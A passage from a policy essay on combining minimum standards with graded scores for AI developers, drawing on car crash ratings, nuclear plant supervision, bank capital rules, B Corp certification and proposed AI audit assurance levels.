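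For AI, a limit of 1% on the annual chance of a catastrophe would be close to what people care about, but nobody could tell if a company moved from 0.9% to 1.1%. A ban on releasing a model before outside testers have examined it is cruder, as precise rules usually are, but everyone can tell whether the examination took place. A visible line is also harder to weaken without anyone noticing, whereas if a regulator accepts 1.1% because it is close to 1%, the next company can ask for 1.2%.

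One writer in the argument about Anthropic made a similar case for refusing to join a race towards technology that could cause extinction. He called this a natural place to draw a line and argued that people decide better with firm rules, because they can't calculate all the consequences of each act. His opponent replied that people who disagree about the consequences of an act will also disagree about those of a rule. That is true, but they may still find it easier to agree on a rule if each knows the others will notice when somebody breaks it.

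Schelling's argument shows that a line can be useful, but it doesn't show that wrongness begins there. British drivers keep to the left because other drivers do, and Parliament could change the rule. Most people don't think of the ban on torture this way. Moore quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who accepts that it is good for people to be deeply reluctant to torture children, but finds it almost impossible to see that reluctance as "a merely useful inhibition".

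Some consequentialists judge rules by their results and then judge acts by whether they follow the rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains. On this view, breaking a useful rule can be wrong even when it does no harm. Norcross would say only that the rule is useful, not that breaking it is wrong.

If a 1% limit is a convention, the regulator should change it when evidence shows that another number would work better, and shouldn't call a company at 0.9% innocent and one at 1.1% wicked. If the limit marks a moral fact, new evidence might show that the regulator had put it in the wrong place, but companies and governments couldn't change the correct place by agreement.

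Even a line set by convention can create real duties once other people rely on it. Once developers share a safety test, one that skips it gives its rivals a reason to skip it too. Similarly, a learner driver who fails with 16 minor faults is hardly more dangerous than one who passes with 15, but it would be wrong for the driver who failed to ignore the result and drive alone.

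## Can a minimum and a score be combined?

A minimum and a score can be combined, and regulators of cars, nuclear plants and banks already use both. In the simplest design, an assessor fails any company that falls below a required level in any area, and publishes a score for each company that passes. The minimum deals with the worst conduct, and the score gives companies that already meet it a reason to improve further. In the effort model used earlier, a ban on companies below 2.0 and a reward of $0.5 billion per point would together produce 2.05 points of total improvement, compared with 1.8 from the ban alone and 0.75 from the reward alone.

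### Cars: a legal minimum with public stars

Every new car sold in the United States has to meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as windscreen wipers and crash protection. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet these standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also crash-tests a selection of new models and rates each from one to five stars.

NHTSA tells car buyers that its stars measure protection beyond what the law requires. Testers run a car into a fixed barrier at 35 mph, hit another from the side, pull one sideways into a pole and assess how easily the model rolls over. The agency turns the results into probabilities of injury and weights them by how many real injuries each kind of crash causes. It then compares the total with the average for all cars, so the stars are a relative measure, unlike the absolute legal minimum. Five stars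 mean a much lower risk than average.

Buyers can compare overall star ratings only between cars of the same class whose weights differ by no more than 250 pounds, because the cars are tested against a fixed barrier, and hitting one is like hitting a car of equal weight. A small car with five stars may protect its occupants less well than a large one with four. Scores for AI developers would have a similar limit if the same safeguards could earn the same grade for a weak model and a far more dangerous one.

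### Nuclear plants: a licence followed by graded supervision

A nuclear plant needs a licence before it can run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then keeps grading it under a system it adopted in 2000, which NRC's *ROP Framework* describes:

1. Every three months, the operator reports figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Inspectors check the figures and look for other problems.
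2. The NRC gives each figure and each inspection finding a colour. For findings, green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high.
3. A table called the action matrix turns the colours into one of five levels of response.
4. The response ranges from routine inspections to extra inspections, legal orders and suspension of the operating licence.

*Reactor Performance* (2024), by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, explains that reactors meeting the standards are in Column 1 of the matrix. The NRC's regional offices give extra attention to reactors in Columns 2 and 3, and its headquarters steps in for Columns 4 and 5.

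Good results in one area don't cancel bad ones in another. A single red finding from late 2010 put the Browns Ferry 1 reactor in Alabama into Column 4, according to NRC records. A plant with a white or yellow performance figure still meets its safety objectives, so the agency can act while some margin remains. The agency also has options short of closing a plant, which makes it more likely to act.

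Early action doesn't guarantee quick improvement, though. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) found that nearly 20% of operating reactors had spent at least 40% of the previous decade in the poorer columns.

### Banks: a minimum with confidential grades

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. International rules require a bank's highest-quality capital to equal at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus buffers. American regulators sort banks into five categories by capital and normally must take over or close a bank within 90 days after it falls into the lowest.

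Supervisors also grade each American bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. They then give it an overall grade, which isn't a simple average of the six. The grades affect how closely supervisors watch the bank and how much it pays for deposit insurance. Banks aren't allowed to publish their grades, partly because a bad one could cause depositors to rush to withdraw their money.

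When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its reported capital, which left out large unrealised losses on its bonds, was well above the minimum. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank and had lowered their rating of its governance the year before. Depositors could see that the bank met the public minimum, but they couldn't see that its supervisors were worried.

There is less reason to keep an AI developer's grade secret than a bank's, because a bad grade wouldn't cause a bank run. But details about weak security could help thieves, so there is more reason to withhold those. The NRC publishes its colours for most areas but withholds detailed findings on security.

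### A ladder of several pass marks

An assessor can also set several pass marks, each with its own reward. Under version 4 of LEED, an American certificate for green buildings, a building must first meet prerequisites that earn no points. It then needs 40 points for basic certification, 50 for silver, 60 for gold and 80 for platinum. A builder who could never reach platinum may still try for silver. But builders can also stop improving once they reach a level, much like the refrigerators that clustered at both the federal limit and the Energy Star requirement.

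### Why B Lab dropped its score

B Lab, an American nonprofit, certifies companies as "B Corps" if they meet its social and environmental standards. For most of B Lab's history, a company needed 80 points out of 200, and the BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing* explains that a company could make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. None of the five areas had its own minimum, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. B Lab also published companies' scores, so it combined a minimum with a score, but both were based on the same total.

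In 2022 B Lab certified the coffee company Nespresso, which belongs to Nestlé. Two years earlier, Nespresso had faced accusations that some of its suppliers in Guatemala employed young children. The company said it had zero tolerance of child labour and would act immediately, and it defends its certificate as the result of a rigorous assessment. Nespresso scored 84.3 points, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported, and could use the same logo as the soap maker Dr. Bronner's, which had the highest score ever awarded, 206.7.

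Dr. Bronner's (2025) announced that it would give up its certificate because it found sharing a logo with such multinationals "unacceptable". It wanted B Lab to require large companies to get independent certification for all their major supply chains. It also reported that the median company completing the assessment scored 50.9, so the pass mark of 80 excluded most of them.

B Lab published new standards in April 2025.

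| | Old standards | New standards |
|---|---|---|
| What a company needs | 80 points from any mix of areas | Minimum requirements in each of seven areas |
| What the public sees | A pass and a score | A pass |
| Who checks | B Lab | Independent auditors |
| Improvement after certification | Few specific requirements | Further required steps after three and five years |

B Lab called the flexible score valuable in *Evolving the Standards for B Corp Certification* but acknowledged its "limitations and challenges". It wanted clearer requirements that concentrated on what mattered most. In answers to companies' questions, it said it dropped the score to shift attention from individual results to what companies achieve together. It had considered recognising companies that exceeded the requirements and decided against it, but it is still looking for ways to reward strong performance. Chris Turner,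 who runs B Lab UK, told the BBC that the change was not aimed at multinationals.

The new rule addresses the complaint about offsetting but not the one about supply chains, and Dr. Bronner's left anyway. It also removes the figures that let customers distinguish Dr. Bronner's from Nespresso.

The minimum varies between companies. Larger companies face more requirements, and the law firm Linklaters notes that companies in some countries may opt out of 10% to 15% of the detailed ones. Even so, Melodie Reynolds, who runs a small cosmetics company, told Beauty Independent (*Facing Criticism, B Lab Unveils Stronger B Corp Certification Standards*) that the change could favour large firms, because hers has no legal department or sustainability officer.

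There are few results so far. The first nine of more than 10,800 B Corps passed in June 2026, according to Pioneers Post's *Ricola and Rituals among first B Corps certified under new standards* (2026). All nine had been B Corps for years. In September, B Lab UK's *First UK companies certify as B Corps* (2026) announced a first British group of 18, though its list names 20. These companies chose to go early, so they were probably among the best prepared, and neither announcement gives the number that tried and failed. Only a full round of recertification will show whether the weaker companies improve, leave or persuade B Lab to relax the requirements.

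### Grading the audit of an AI company

A minimum for AI developers is of little use if auditors can't tell who meets it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, led the work.

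| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What an audit can detect | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Obvious dangers and basic failures | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | About $1 million or more | Carelessness, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Sophisticated fraud and secret training |
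| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, auditors examine one AI system and largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff across several departments and check that the model they received is the one in use. At AAL-3, they would have access to everything, and at AAL-4 they would also make surprise inspections and check the computing hardware.

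The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Suppose half of all developers meet some minimum, and auditors pass 95% of those. If a short audit also passes 60% of the developers that fall short, a developer that passes has only a 61% chance of meeting the minimum. If a deeper audit passes 10% of the developers that fall short, the chance is about 90%. A company could therefore mislead customers by advertising a pass without saying which level the audit reached, or by advertising the level and leaving out what the auditor found.

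Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every company whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. Because an AI system can change within days, they also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the company makes a major change, whereas a B Corp goes years between checks.

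### A common standard for biological safeguards

Auditors also need to know what counts as adequate. GovAI's 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the problem that developers have no agreed way to judge their safeguards. Its seven recommendations follow four principles:

- Companies should report results on shared tests, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests.
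- They should report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
- They should specify how safeguards will become stronger as a model offers more biological help, and reassess them when new evidence appears.
- They should give vetted scientists access to more of a model's abilities, with extra oversight to compensate.

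The principle about platforms addresses gaps like the one in Anthropic's filters on the platforms its contractors used. A single score for the model would have hidden that gap, and separate reports would have revealed it only if somebody had checked each platform.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine the results and indicate which kinds of attacker a set of safeguards could withstand. A regulator could then require protection against a lone novice for one model and against a well-funded group for a more capable one. But the levels are only a preliminary framework, and somebody would still have to decide which level each model needs.

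FAR.AI took a similar approach in July 2026 by publishing the ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* alongside a minimum standard based on safeguards that some developers already use.

### Does the minimum become the target?

Companies stop at the minimum when they gain nothing by going further. Column 1 of the NRC's matrix holds every reactor that meets the standards, so an operator can't earn a better column by exceeding them. B Lab now has the same problem, although it does require companies to take further steps after three and five years.

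American carmakers went well beyond the legal minimum. By 2010, five-star results dominated NHTSA's frontal and side tests. The star ratings may have encouraged this, but customers, insurers and lawsuits also give manufacturers reasons to build safer cars. The graded part of a combined system has to affect sales, fees or something else a company cares about. A government could use an AI developer's score to decide which models to buy, or inspect companies with a long record of high scores less often.

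### Does a good score excuse a failure?

A high score shouldn't hide a failed minimum, but readers may miss the failure if the score is more prominent. NHTSA's crash tests sometimes reveal a problem that its star ratings leave out, such as leaking fuel or a door that opens in a crash. The car keeps its stars, and the agency puts a warning symbol beside them. A buyer who filters a list by stars could overlook the symbol.

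If AI ratings set minimums, companies with high overall scores would often fail. For example, if the AI Safety Index required at least a D+ in every domain, Google DeepMind would fail despite having the third-highest score of nine companies. An assessor could withhold the scores of companies that fail, but then nobody could see whether they were improving. If the assessor instead replaced only the overall grade with "fail" and still published the domain grades, readers could track improvement without seeing a high overall grade for a company that failed.

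Officials can also excuse a company themselves. The Monticello reactor in Minnesota entered Column 3 in 2013 because of a yellow finding. Inspectors closed the finding in December 2014, but the plant received a new security finding in the same quarter, and under the matrix it belonged in Column 4. A senior official moved it to Column 2 instead, according to the NRC. That may have been fair to a plant that had fixed its earlier problem. The NRC publishes these exceptions, so outsiders can at least see how often it makes them. Without such a record, a large AI company could privately negotiate an exemption from a minimum.

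### Who raises the minimum?

Scores can help prepare for a stricter minimum by showing what the better companies can do. Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver doesn't react, was already part of NHTSA's ratings programme when the agency made it a legal requirement in May 2024. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) then toughened the ratings tests and designed them so that one braking system could satisfy both the tests and the legal requirement. Companies that expect scores to lead to a stricter minimum may hold back, as refrigerator manufacturers possibly did.

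The scores also need updating. When NHTSA made its scale stricter for 2011 models, only two of the first 33 cars it tested got five stars overall and 28 got four, according to *New NHTSA Safety Ratings Released* (2010). The scale has since become crowded again. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls five stars "a mere participation trophy" because nearly all manufacturers earn four or five.

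Congress tried to prevent this by requiring NHTSA to keep a ten-year plan for the ratings and revise it at least every four years. But NHTSA (2025) postponed the latest changes from 2026 to 2027 models after a request from the carmakers' trade association. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency proposed delaying several later changes by another one or two years. A duty to review a standard is evidently weaker than a rule that tightens the standard automatically unless the regulator publishes a reason not to.

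Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body that would write the standards for AI audits, subject to government approval, and could remove an auditor's accreditation. The body could revise standards faster than a legislature, but AI companies would have a strong incentive to influence it.

### What if no company meets it?

When nobody can meet the minimum, a regulator can still enforce it, postpone it or phase it in. The new American braking standard shows how hard it can be to establish that nobody can comply. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025) reported that manufacturers had sued, calling this "practically impossible with available technology". Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* replied that the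 regulator, NHTSA, had already shown it was feasible and had given manufacturers five years to prepare. In April 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) described the standard as still unresolved. The law firm Sidley notes that the government's 2026 plans include changing the standard's starting date and tests.

If no one can meet a minimum, the right response depends on where the minimum came from. American law requires car safety standards to be practicable, so proof that no manufacturer can comply with a standard is a good reason to change it. Nuclear law is stricter. A federal court held in 1987 that the NRC must ensure adequate protection of the public without regard to cost, so a plant that can't provide it may not run.

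Lawmakers writing an AI law would have to choose between these approaches before anyone knew which companies would fail. If they based the minimum on the best current practice, at least one company could probably meet each part of it. If they based it on tolerable risk, every company might fail, as all nine would if the AI Safety Index required a C for existential safety. Lowering the minimum so that some companies could pass would not reduce the risk.

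Lawmakers could soften the effect by applying the minimum only to models more capable than those already in use, so that hospitals and businesses don't lose services they rely on. They could also let a developer that falls slightly short continue under closer supervision, much as the NRC does. This permission would need an expiry date, or developers might stay below the standard for years, as many reactors did.
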